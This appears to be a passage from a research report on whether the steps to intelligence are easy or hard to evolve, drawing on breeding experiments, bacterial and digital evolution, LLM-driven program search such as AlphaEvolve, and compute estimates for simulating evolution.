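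Ten earlier species is a lot, however, and one or two would barely change the estimate. The traits that support technology also increase the benefits of intelligence, so a species that lacked most of them would probably not have evolved a brain that uses so much energy. Fossil skulls also show that the largest mammal and bird brains grew gradually over the past 100 million years or so. The skull of a mammal with human-level intelligence from 60 million years ago would look extraordinary beside others of its time. Soft-bodied animals leave no skulls, so fossils can't rule out an exceptionally clever ancient octopus. If several lost species were closely related, they would not show that every step was easy, because they could all have inherited the result of the same hard step.

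## Breeding, genetics and laboratory evolution

Crows, dolphins and apes may have stopped short of human-level intelligence because helpful mutations were rare, or because cleverer individuals seldom left more offspring. Breeding experiments can help separate these explanations, since the breeder decides which animals reproduce. If a population selected for learning soon learns better, it already had the necessary variants, and something else must have held it back in nature. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, suspects that the drawbacks of learning held it back. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists the further possibility that natural selection was not favouring better learning in the first place.

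### Guppies with larger brains

Comparisons between species leave doubt about what a large brain is good for. In *A critique of comparative studies of brain size*, Healy and Rowe reviewed a literature of more than 50 such analyses and found substantial problems, including uncertainty over what brain size means. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) instead bred large-brained and small-brained fish from the same wild stock.

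The researchers began with three separate groups of 75 pairs of guppies. They could weigh a brain only by dissecting the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods, killed the parents and then chose which offspring to keep. According to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, they started a large-brained line with offspring from the quarter of pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and a small-brained line with offspring from the bottom quarter. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the lines differed by 9% in relative brain size after two generations. All three groups responded quickly and in the same way, which suggests that selection acted on variants the wild fish already carried.

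To test learning, the researchers put a card with two symbols at one side of a fish's tank and a card with four at the other, with food beside only one of them. They later showed the cards without food and noted which side the fish swam to first. During training the four symbols were half the size of the two, but in the test all the symbols were the same size, so a fish could not use symbol size to choose the right card. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer young.

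Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that the test had measured learning ability. For example, large-brained fish might have been hungrier or preferred four symbols to two before any training. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that the fish got no other food during the experiment, so all of them must have eaten during training. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference for either number, and in a separate experiment with 24 females, the large-brained fish were no more willing to eat than the small-brained fish.

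Tests this small can easily miss a modest difference. Using three independent groups is a better safeguard against accidental bias, but it doesn't help if a larger brain regularly comes with another trait that affects the test. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *ARTIFICIAL SELECTION ON RELATIVE BRAIN SIZE REVEALS A POSITIVE GENETIC CORRELATION*, found that the large-brained lines also had a more "proactive" personality, and a bolder fish might do well in some tests without learning any faster.

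Later results are mixed. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, a larger brain helped only females to survive. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and found no link between brain size and how the fish learned. The lines had differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons by the fifth generation, so too small a difference in brains is unlikely to explain that result.

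The guppies are good evidence that brain size can change quickly and that larger brains come at the expense of other traits, but weaker evidence that a larger brain improves learning in general. Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who helped develop the idea that brains and guts compete for energy, said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she would be wary of extending the result to other species before someone had repeated the work in mammals such as mice.

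### Flies that learn faster

Selecting for learning itself avoids the question of how to interpret brain size. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept eight populations in conditions that rewarded learning and eight control populations in conditions that did not. In each generation, 150 flies from each population could lay eggs on an orange or a pineapple jelly, one of which contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies can taste but not smell. A few hours later the flies got fresh jellies without quinine. In the selected populations, the next generation came only from eggs then laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. The bitter flavour alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for either flavour would not have helped in the long run.

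At first the flies showed no detectable learning in this test, and the control populations never did. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected populations clearly avoided the flavour that had been bitter. Control flies could reach similar scores with enough training, so the selected flies had become faster learners. According to Kawecki's review, they also remembered for longer, still showing a preference after three hours without reminders, while control flies had lost most of theirs after one.

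The improvement extended beyond fruit and egg-laying. When researchers paired an odour with violent shaking, the selected flies learned to avoid the odour better than the controls did and remembered it better a day later. Selection on one narrow task had therefore improved a somewhat broader ability, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to produce general intelligence by rewarding particular skills. However, both tasks required flies to link a smell with something unpleasant, which is a very small part of intelligence.

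There was probably also more than one genetic route to this small gain in learning, because populations from one stock evolved it through different genetic changes within a few dozen generations. Kawecki and Mery (2006), in *Genetically idiosyncratic responses of Drosophila melanogaster populations to selection*, crossed five of the selected lines in all ten possible pairs. The offspring of four crosses learned about as well as their parents. Those of the other six did worse, and four of these six crosses showed no detectable learning. Closer study of one pair of lines suggested that each had improved through variants in different genes, and that these variants were recessive, meaning they have an effect only in an animal that inherits two copies. A hybrid would then have only one copy of each variant and lose both improvements.

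The flies selected for better learning were, however, worse competitors as larvae when food was short. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, raised larvae from the selected and control lines on too little food, each alongside a standard strain of white-eyed competitors. Control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their tests, and selected flies only about 55% in theirs. That is about four control flies per white-eyed survivor but only 1.2 selected flies, a drop of about 70%. The selected lines had evolved on ample food, where this weakness hardly mattered. In a crowded rotten fruit, better learning would have to bring a very large benefit to make up for it.

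The selected flies also aged faster. Females' lives were 15% shorter than those of controls and males' were 10% shorter, though Kawecki notes that wild flies seldom live long enough for this to matter. Both trade-offs also worked in reverse. Flies bred to age slowly, or to develop on poor food, were worse learners. This suggests that selection was not just removing harmful mutations, which should have improved the flies' health too. At least some of the variants helped learning but harmed something else, so their value depended on the environment.

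In other experiments, selection failed to improve learning, or improved it with no detectable drawback. Kawecki reports that one attempt to breed flies to avoid an odour paired with shaking produced no change. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* describes another failure. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitic wasps bred for fast learning with control wasps and found no difference in lifespan, fat or fertility. The wasps slowly lost their learning advantage when selection stopped, so it probably carried a small disadvantage.

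Better learning can also affect how easily later traits evolve. In another fly experiment that Kawecski describes, some populations could choose between flavours only by inborn preference, while others could also learn which to choose. Learning slowed the evolution of an inborn preference for orange, which the flies already slightly favoured, but sped it up for pineapple, which they initially disliked. Kawecki's tentative explanation is that experience changes the behaviour of undecided flies most. When most flies already prefer the good flavour, learning helps the worst flies catch up and hides their genetic disadvantage. When most flies dislike it, those least biased against it are the most likely to try it and learn from it, so a small genetic advantage becomes a larger one.

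### Breeding compared with the fossil record

Hominin brains tripled in size over the roughly 120,000 generations of the fossil series, a growth rate of about 0.0009% per generation. The large-brained and small-brained guppy lines differed by 9% after two generations. If each line accounted for half of that difference, it changed by a little over 2% per generation, about 2,500 times as fast as hominin brains grew.

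The guppy lines could not have kept diverging like this indefinitely. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a difference of 13.6% between them in the fourth generation, so they were diverging at only about half the earlier pace. Breeding for a few generations mostly uses up existing genetic variants, while a population that evolves for millions of years also gains new ones.

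A better comparison is the strength of selection needed in each case. A standard formula, the breeder's equation, is

R = h² × S

where R is the change in the average from one generation to the next, h² is the heritable share of the variation, and S is how far the parents' average exceeds that of the whole population. The fossil series gives an R of about 0.00009 standard deviations for hominin brains. If half the variation was heritable, S was about 0.00018. For a population with modern brains, parents would need to have brains only about a fortieth of a cubic centimetre larger than average. In the first round of guppy breeding, choosing the top quarter of pairs gives an S of about 0.9, or 5,000 times as much.

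Even if only 1% of the variation in hominin brains was heritable, the selection required would have been a hundred times weaker than the breeders' selection. This supports the view, already suggested by the fossils, that hominins had enough genetic variants for larger brains but net selection for larger brains was extremely weak.

But this conclusion applies only to brain size. If more neurons became worth their energy only after a rare change in the brain's organization, variation in size could be plentiful even while the variants that mattered more were in severe shortage. The fly experiments don't settle this either, because a species far below the human level may still have many easy improvements available that a species near it has already used.

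### Variation among people

People also differ in intelligence, partly for genetic reasons. Geneticists have linked many common variants to differences in test scores, nearly all with tiny effects. If such effects simply add up, combining existing variants could take a population far beyond its present range of intelligence.

Suppose 1,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, and each has a helpful and an unhelpful version. Suppose also that the two versions are equally common and that every place has the same size of effect. Everyone carries two copies of each place, so the average person has 1,000 helpful copies out of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 22. Someone with all 2,000 would be about 45 standard deviations above the average. The effects would surely stop adding up long before that, but even a small part of that gain would produce someone more intelligent than any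 human who has ever lived.

Some people also argue from human variation, without using genetics, that small gains in intelligence must be easy. They say the brains of the least and most intelligent people look nearly identical, so the changes that separate these people must be small. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, an article for the research group AI Impacts, replies that the most intelligent people may have more intact versions of the same design. She gives the analogy of a rocket car with a broken fuel tank. It may be as slow as the first car ever built, but an afternoon's repair could make it extremely fast, because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already been done.

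Grace argues that harmful mutations could produce wide variation in intelligence however hard it is to improve the design. In the simplest model, mutation adds U harmful mutations per birth, and each lowers reproductive success by a fraction s. The number stops rising when selection removes them as fast as they arise, so the average person carries

n = U ÷ s

If each birth adds an average of half a new harmful mutation, and each mutation reduces reproduction by 0.1%, the average number a person carries, n, is 500. The number varies from person to person by chance, with a standard deviation of about √500, or 22. If each mutation slightly lowers intelligence, people will differ a good deal in intelligence regardless of how many improvements to the design are possible.

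Human variation is therefore weak evidence that gains are easy. Suppose that if gains are hard, there is a 70% chance that harmful mutations alone would produce variation this wide. Even if such variation were certain when gains are easy, observing it would multiply the odds that gains are easy by only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. Grace doesn't give a number for the chance that harmful mutations alone would produce this variation, but she thinks it shouldn't be very low without further evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of finding an improvement.

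Genetic studies may eventually show how much of the variation comes from harmful mutations. Selection tends to keep clearly harmful variants rare, so the common ones may do too little harm for selection to remove, or may have benefits elsewhere, as some of the flies' variants do. Whether a gain comes from repair or redesign makes little difference to a breeder, but it matters much more for estimating how many paths lead from simple nervous systems to humans, because repair alone would not take a population beyond an ape's brain.

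A commenter on Grace's article suggested that general intelligence might not be useful until it is close to the human level. Grace replied that we should then expect a gap, as with flight, where some animals fly well and others can't fly at all. She said that animals instead seem to span a range of intelligence, though she was unsure of this. Such a range would fit the evidence from primates and carnivores that the earlier gains in intelligence are useful in many habitats.

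### A gene that only humans have

Studies of single genes provide some evidence about redesign. The gene ARHGAP11B exists only in humans. *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* dates its origin to about 5 million years ago, when a copying error duplicated part of an older gene. A later change to a single DNA letter gave the new gene's protein a different ending. In a human fetus, the gene increases the number of basal progenitors, cells that divide to produce cortical neurons.

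Researchers have added ARHGAP11B to several other mammals. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that the gene produced extra progenitors in mouse embryos and, in half of the cases, folds in a cortex that is normally smooth. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) reports that ferrets with the gene produced neurons for longer and ended up with more of them in the upper layers of the cortex. Marmosets, which are monkeys, are a closer test of what the gene did in human ancestors. Marmoset fetuses with the gene and its normal human on-switch developed a larger, folded cortex, but nobody knows whether they would have become more intelligent. Mice with natural amounts of the protein did perform better on cognitive tests and also had a larger cortex, according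 to *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*.

These results suggest that very few genetic changes can give a brain many more neurons, and perhaps make it somewhat more intelligent, apparently because mammals already have most of the machinery for building a larger cortex. But researchers picked this gene because it is unique to humans and active in the fetal cortex, so its effects are a poor guide to those of a typical mutation. Laboratory mice are also fed, so the results don't show whether a larger brain would be worth the extra food it requires in the wild.

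The dates are another reason for caution. About 2 million years after the duplication, *Australopithecus* still had a brain about a third the size of ours. Perhaps the single-letter change came much later, or perhaps the gene had little effect, or its drawbacks outweighed its benefits, until hominins had other genes or a better diet.

### Bacteria that learned to eat citrate

A long experiment on bacteria shows how a small gain can depend on earlier mutations. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve initially identical populations of *E. coli* and began moving them to fresh medium every day. The medium contains a little glucose and also citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reported that one population had evolved the ability to use citrate with oxygen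 present after more than 30,000 generations. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) noted that it was still the only one after 30 years.

Lenski's group froze samples every 500 generations, so Blount and colleagues could restart evolution from different points in the population's history. Bacteria from later samples were more likely to evolve citrate use than bacteria from earlier ones, which indicates that earlier mutations had made this change more likely.

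The final steps were simple. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is silent when oxygen is present. According to *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), a duplication placed a copy of the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. The bacteria could then use citrate only very weakly, until a mutation affecting a second transporter made the ability strong. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that bacteria with just these two changes could use citrate fully, but the trait apparently couldn't evolve this way without the earlier mutations. Leon and colleagues conclude that a lineage also had to keep its potential to evolve the trait until competition from other improvements died down.

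The experiment has now run for more than 63,000 generations, and one of its twelve populations has succeeded. This implies an expected wait of very roughly 700,000 generations, though an estimate based on a single success could easily be several times too high or too low. If gains in intelligence were often like this one, most populations would stall for long periods even when a better design was only two mutations away.

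However, the long wait depended heavily on the environment. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, grew *E. coli* either with citrate as the only food or with a little other food that soon ran out. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations, and found the same kinds of mutation as in Lenski's experiment. They concluded that the trait had been rare in that experiment only because of its conditions.

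One especially close comparison with Lenski's experiment used his ancestral strain and an equivalent medium, but left the bacteria for a week between transfers instead of a day. After the glucose ran out, any mutant that could use citrate had days to multiply while the others starved. A citrate-using strain appeared after 63 days, or about 54 generations at roughly six per week. Lenski's experiment took around 600 times as many generations.

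The replay results still hold, since the later samples did have an advantage under daily transfers. But the same gain can depend on a long history in one environment and hardly at all in another. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* found that evolution can be highly repeatable even when many of its mutations depend on earlier ones.

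Van Hofwegen and colleagues' result is encouraging for anyone trying to evolve intelligence, because changing the schedule of rewards removed a delay of tens of thousands of generations. But their bacteria only had to switch on a gene they already had. When the researchers deleted that gene, which encodes the citrate transporter, the same direct selection produced no citrate-using mutants.

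## Evolving intelligence in computers

Van Hofwegen and colleagues' bacteria started with the gene they needed. In a computer, researchers can instead start with programs that only copy themselves, and can record every mutation that follows. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used such programs to test whether a complex ability evolves more readily when the environment also rewards simpler ones.

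### Rewarding the intermediate steps

The programs, called digital organisms, ran on a software platform named Avida. Each had a genome built from 26 kinds of simple instructions. The ancestor's genome had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Copying errors gave each of its offspring an average of 0.225 mutations. A population held 3,600 organisms, and each newborn replaced an existing one, so programs that copied themselves faster became more common.

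An organism could get more energy, and so run faster, by performing logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The two easiest functions each doubled its energy. The hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match. Organisms had only one basic logic instruction, and EQU requires at least five uses of it, more than any of the other eight functions. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

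They let populations evolve for about 16,000 generations in environments that differed only in what they rewarded.

| Functions the environment rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

All fifty populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tried about 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million in populations rewarded for all nine functions. If each population had had even a 6% chance of evolving EQU, all fifty would have failed less than 5% of the time. EQU might still have evolved in a much longer run, but removing the rewards for simpler functions made it far harder to evolve.

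Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population mutation by mutation. Its first organism with EQU was 111 steps from the ancestor. Of those steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 reduced it. EQU appeared with a single mutation, but it depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, and 22 of these also served simpler functions. Selection had therefore assembled and preserved most of the parts before EQU existed.

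The mutation just before EQU evolved more than halved fitness by destroying one of the simplest functions. Only two organisms ever had that genome. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the first organism with EQU, that organism could no longer perform EQU, so this lineage had crossed a small fitness valley. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

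The populations reached EQU by very different paths of 51 to 721 steps, although 16 mutations would have been enough in principle. No particular simpler function was essential. At least one population succeeded in each of the 36 environments that left out one or two rewards, and their overall success rate of 34% was not clearly lower than the 46% with every reward in place. Substitutes have the same effect in the toy calculation, where an environment can fail to reward one form of a gain and still contain a complete path.

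However, the rewards were enormous by natural standards. A 1% advantage is substantial for an animal, while the smallest reward in Avida doubled an organism's energy. An organism that performed all nine functions would get about 34 million (2²⁵) times as much energy as one of the same length that performed none. Large rewards mattered because new functions often broke old ones. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU would have been harmful overall if EQU had earned nothing. With smaller rewards, the same mutations would still have occurred, but selection would have worked against some of them.

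Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that builds on simpler useful ones. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this. Their answer is good if the objection is about whether complex abilities can evolve in small steps. But the hard paths hypothesis is about how many environments reward such steps. The researchers supplied the rewards themselves, knowing which functions EQU could build on, and nobody has a comparable list of what general intelligence could build on.

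### Environments that generate new challenges

A programmer who can't list the steps might instead build a world that keeps producing new ones, for example through competition. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a world with movable objects. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network to make rewarded behaviour more likely, so this was not strictly evolution. But each side's progress changed what was worth learning for the other, much as happens between predators and prey.

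At first the hiders just ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters, and after another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get into them. The hiders then learned to defend against the ramps. The researchers had expected progress to end there, but two more strategies followed, for a total of up to six. The agents got no direct reward for touching or exploring anything. Each strategy became useful only because of what the opponents had already learned. The researchers found that the scale of training was critical for getting through the whole sequence.

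All six strategies were still ways of playing hide-and-seek. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) argues that no amount of competition at a fixed task will produce an intelligence that can write poetry or invent mathematics, and that the task has to change. Its algorithm therefore evolves environments together with the agents that try to solve them.

POET starts with flat ground and a two-legged walker whose neural network has random settings. It then repeats three operations:

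1. It randomly alters environments where the walkers are doing well, by adding or changing stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. It keeps only the results that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and prefers the most unusual ones.
2. It improves the walker in each environment by trying many slightly different versions of its network and moving the settings towards the versions that score best.
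3. It tests whether a walker from one environment does better in another than the walker already there, and if so, replaces that walker with a copy.

The filter in the first operation keeps each required improvement small. An earlier algorithm, which evolved mazes along with the programs that solved them, discarded any maze that no current program could solve. POET also keeps challenges that a walker seems likely to solve after some more practice, so it can include some that are slightly too hard for every current walker.

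The transfers let a walker that evolved in one environment replace one that is stuck on a minor peak in another. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a gait with one leg held up. On flat ground this gait wastes energy and ranks last, but among tall stumps it ranks first, because the walker can step over them. According to Wang and colleagues, one of the main findings with the original POET was that transfers between environments were essential for solving increasingly difficult courses.

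They also explain that the original system would eventually run out of new challenges because it described each course with only a few numbers, such as the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps. Their improved version can generate much more varied courses, and it counts a course as new if that course changes the ranking of the walkers. They report that this version produced many courses that other methods could not solve.

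Even so, the improved system evolved only ways of walking over obstacles. That fits the hard paths hypothesis, since an environment can keep generating harder problems without rewarding anything beyond a narrow skill. But it is weak evidence, because the systems were so small. The original walker's network had two layers of 40 units, or about 2,800 adjustable numbers, and no choice of environment could have made it generally intelligent. The walker also could not evolve a different body, as creatures in some other simulations can.

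### Language models that propose the changes

Most evolutionary algorithms make changes at random. Some recent systems instead use a large language model to generate the changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes one that keeps a database of programs and gives selected ones to a language model, which writes new versions. The system automatically runs and scores these versions, then uses the most promising in later rounds.

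AlphaEvolve needed 15 mutations to design a procedure for finding faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The procedure found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%.

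Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the system took two days to find better rules for deciding what a computer keeps in its fast memory, work that had taken people months. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to a famous theoretical problem. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps, and the paper lowers the upper bound on ω to 2.371177. For this result, AlphaEvolve helped design a better algorithm for an optimization problem that mathematicians had already formulated.

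These results don't necessarily show that small improvements are easy to find once a computer can score them. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined how four similar systems make progress, using records of 121 runs of 100 rounds each on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming.

The best programs were typically only six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming, whereas evolving EQU in Avida took at least 51 steps. A language model can rewrite much of a program at once and often produces something that works, so it can skip intermediate designs that a blind process would have to go through. The success of such a system therefore doesn't show that a chain of small, useful changes exists.

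Pelleriti and colleagues also found a lot of wasted effort. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to improve its score. When an automatic search tried just 24 combinations of settings on a program from partway through a run, it matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. Much of the later progress in mathematics was therefore fine-tuning that a simpler method could have done.

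When the researchers gave a language model the same prompt that had led to a breakthrough, it almost never wrote the same program. But the new programs typically scored 76% as high as the original. This suggests that many different programs would have been improvements, at least for a proposer with a language model's knowledge.

Because of that knowledge, these systems do not evolve intelligence from nothing. The models learned from human writing, including a lot of code, before the first round began. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve relies on the models' existing abilities in programming and reasoning and does not train them on the target problem. In the earlier formula, the human knowledge greatly raises μ, the chance that a new variant contains a useful change. That knowledge came from brains that had already evolved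 and from centuries of culture, and the computation counted for a run does not include what it took to produce them.

Prior knowledge can make strategies much easier to find. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeated the 2019 hide-and-seek experiment in a similar game, using an agent that had already been through general training and could reflect on each game and revise its approach. The agent's tool use resembled the main stages of the original experiment, but it did not have to discover everything through tens of millions of games.

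These systems also improve programs for particular tasks, and each task must have an automatic score. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a shortage of good ideas can hold the process back in broader areas of science, and that searching the research literature helped. The closest AlphaEvolve has come to improving its own intelligence is a speedup of about 1% in training the Gemini models it uses. This saves computation but doesn't make the resulting models more intelligent.

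### The cost of repeating evolution

A programmer who wants to evolve intelligence without using human knowledge has to rely on search instead. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation this would take if the programmer simulated all the nervous systems that have existed.

They started with insects. There are about 10¹⁹ alive at any time, and giving each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴ neurons. They added a factor of ten for all other animals, which brings the total to 10²⁵. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life, so

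operations per second = 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × operations per neuron per second

The last term depends on how detailed the simulated neurons are. Shulman and Bostrom give about 1,000 operations per second for a very simple neuron and 1.2 million for an electrically realistic one. A more detailed model could need up to 10,000 times the realistic figure, while one that treats groups of neurons as units could need as little as a thousandth of the simple figure.

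| Type of neuron model | Operations per neuron per second | Operations per second for a one-year run | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Most detailed | 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom state the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end appears to be a thousand times too low. It would be right only if each neuron needed just a thousandth of an operation per second. The correction strengthens their conclusion that even another century of Moore's law would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ operations per second. If speeds grew tenfold every 6.7 years, computers would reach about 10³¹ after a century, which is just short of the stated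 lower end and a thousand times short of the corrected one.

In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra put the evolutionary anchor at about 10⁴¹ operations, close to the corrected lower end. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. Later models may have used more than Grok 4, but even a training run a thousand times larger would fall short of Cotra's figure by a factor of 200 billion.

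To fit evolution into such a run, engineers would have to be about 14 orders of magnitude more efficient than nature on Cotra's figure, and about 25 at the top of the range. Shulman and Bostrom thought the possible efficiency gains were too uncertain to estimate even roughly, and might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A gain of 5 would be far too small, but 25 would close almost the whole gap even at the top of the range.

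### Where easy gains reduce the cost

Cotra treated her figure as something of an upper bound and did not lower it to account for clever engineering. MTAIR's members wanted to estimate the actual difficulty, so they divided by the speed-up factor. This factor combines reductions in population, generations and computation per individual, which are not independent because a smaller population will usually need more generations.

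The formula for the expected wait shows how population size and the number of generations interact. A helpful mutation takes about 1 ÷ (N × μ × 2s) generations to arrive and survive, and each generation contains N individuals. Multiplying the two, N cancels out:

individuals tested per gain ≈ 1 ÷ (2 × μ × s)

Making a population smaller, then, doesn't reduce the number of individuals it uses while waiting for a mutation. It does reduce the number used while the mutation spreads, which takes about 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations. With a mutation rate of one in a billion and a 1% advantage, a population of a billion would use about 80 times as many individuals for the spread as for the wait. A population of a million would use only about 6% as many for the spread as for the wait.

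Easy gains affect two terms in the formula, μ and s. The value of μ is high if many different mutations would produce a gain, and s is high if the gain brings a large net benefit. An engineer can increase s by rewarding intelligence strongly, as in Avida, but can increase μ only if there are suitable designs nearby.

Suppose a path to human-level intelligence consists of 10,000 gains. Suppose also that each individual has a billion simulated neurons, about as many as a raven has in its pallium, and that simulating each neuron takes 1,000 operations per second. A three-hour test of one individual then takes about 10¹⁶ operations. The table assumes a population small enough that the time for mutations to spread adds little.

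| Assumptions | Individuals tested per gain | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation rate of one in a billion, 1% advantage | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Same, but with a 50% advantage | 10⁹ | 10²⁹ |
| 50% advantage and 100 times as many helpful mutations | 10⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| As in the first row, but each test includes a 20-year childhood | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10³⁵ |
| As in the first row, but each gain requires crossing a valley | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10³⁷ |

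The total in the third row is only about twice the estimate for Grok 4. The total in the last row is 50 billion times that in the third, although both rows describe a path of 10,000 gains. The wait in the last row is ten million times as long, as in the earlier example of stochastic tunnelling. These totals are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real number of gains, their mutation rates or whether they form a path. But they show that the difficulty of a typical gain can matter more than any plausible improvement in hardware.

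How much computation each individual needs depends on whether a short test can identify general intelligence. By the definition used here, a human-level system may have to learn a task before it can do it, and a test that stops too early could favour fast instincts over the ability to learn. Programs may also evolve ways to score well without the intended ability. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from the programming contests on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that higher scores on the visible tests didn't carry over to the hidden ones. On one problem, one system gained about 1,600 rating points on the hidden test while another lost about as many, even though both had improved on the visible one. If engineers need longer or more varied tests to prevent this, their advantage over nature shrinks.

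The calculations so far also leave out the computation needed to simulate the surroundings. MTAIR's members point out that earlier estimates usually ignored this because they assumed that brains need much more computation than the world around them. That may be true of humans, but simulating a fruit fly's brain with very simple neurons takes only about 10⁸ operations per second. If simulating the air, plants and other insects around it took 10¹⁰, the surroundings would need a hundred times as much computation as the brain. Using robots would remove the need to simulate the surroundings, but robots can't run faster than real time, and Shulman and Bostrom calculate that repeating important stages of evolution with them might take millions of years.

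Finally, the luck factor multiplies all the computation required. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the factor is 1, meaning luck adds nothing, and a 10% chance that it is a million should expect the computation required to average about 100,000 times the basic amount. Evidence that small gains in intelligence are easy lowers this average mainly by making a factor of a million less likely.

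However, a programmer can save a simulated population and rerun only the stretch where it got stuck, rather than all of evolution, just as Lenski's group restarted bacteria from frozen samples. How much computation bad luck adds then depends on where the hard step is. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under ten million, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total. Even if hominins had been that numerous for 3 million years, simulating all their brains with very simple neurons would take about 10³⁵ operations, less than a billionth of the 3 × 10⁴⁴ for all animals. If the final stretch succeeded only once in a million attempts, repeating it until it worked would take about 10⁴¹ operations, which would add very little to the total.

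Easy gains around the human level therefore do little to reduce the computation needed to evolve intelligence from the first neurons, because nearly all of that computation comes earlier. They matter much more to someone who can start with a system that already has roughly the abilities of an ape. For a programmer starting from the first neurons, it matters more whether the gains between simple nervous systems and apes were easy, and how many other animals the simulation must include for selection to favor those gains.

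## Whether evolving intelligence needs a body

Human intelligence evolved in animals with bodies. A programmer who wants to repeat that history has to simulate bodies and a physical world, unless intelligence can evolve without them. If it can, the programmer could instead use puzzles, games or collections of text, many of which need far less computation. MTAIR's members also mention that much of the activity in an animal's brain may do little for the evolution of intelligence, and that a population without bodies could skip this activity.

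Some people think a body is necessary in principle, and others only in practice. A more modest view is that a body helps, for example by speeding up learning, but that some populations would succeed without one.

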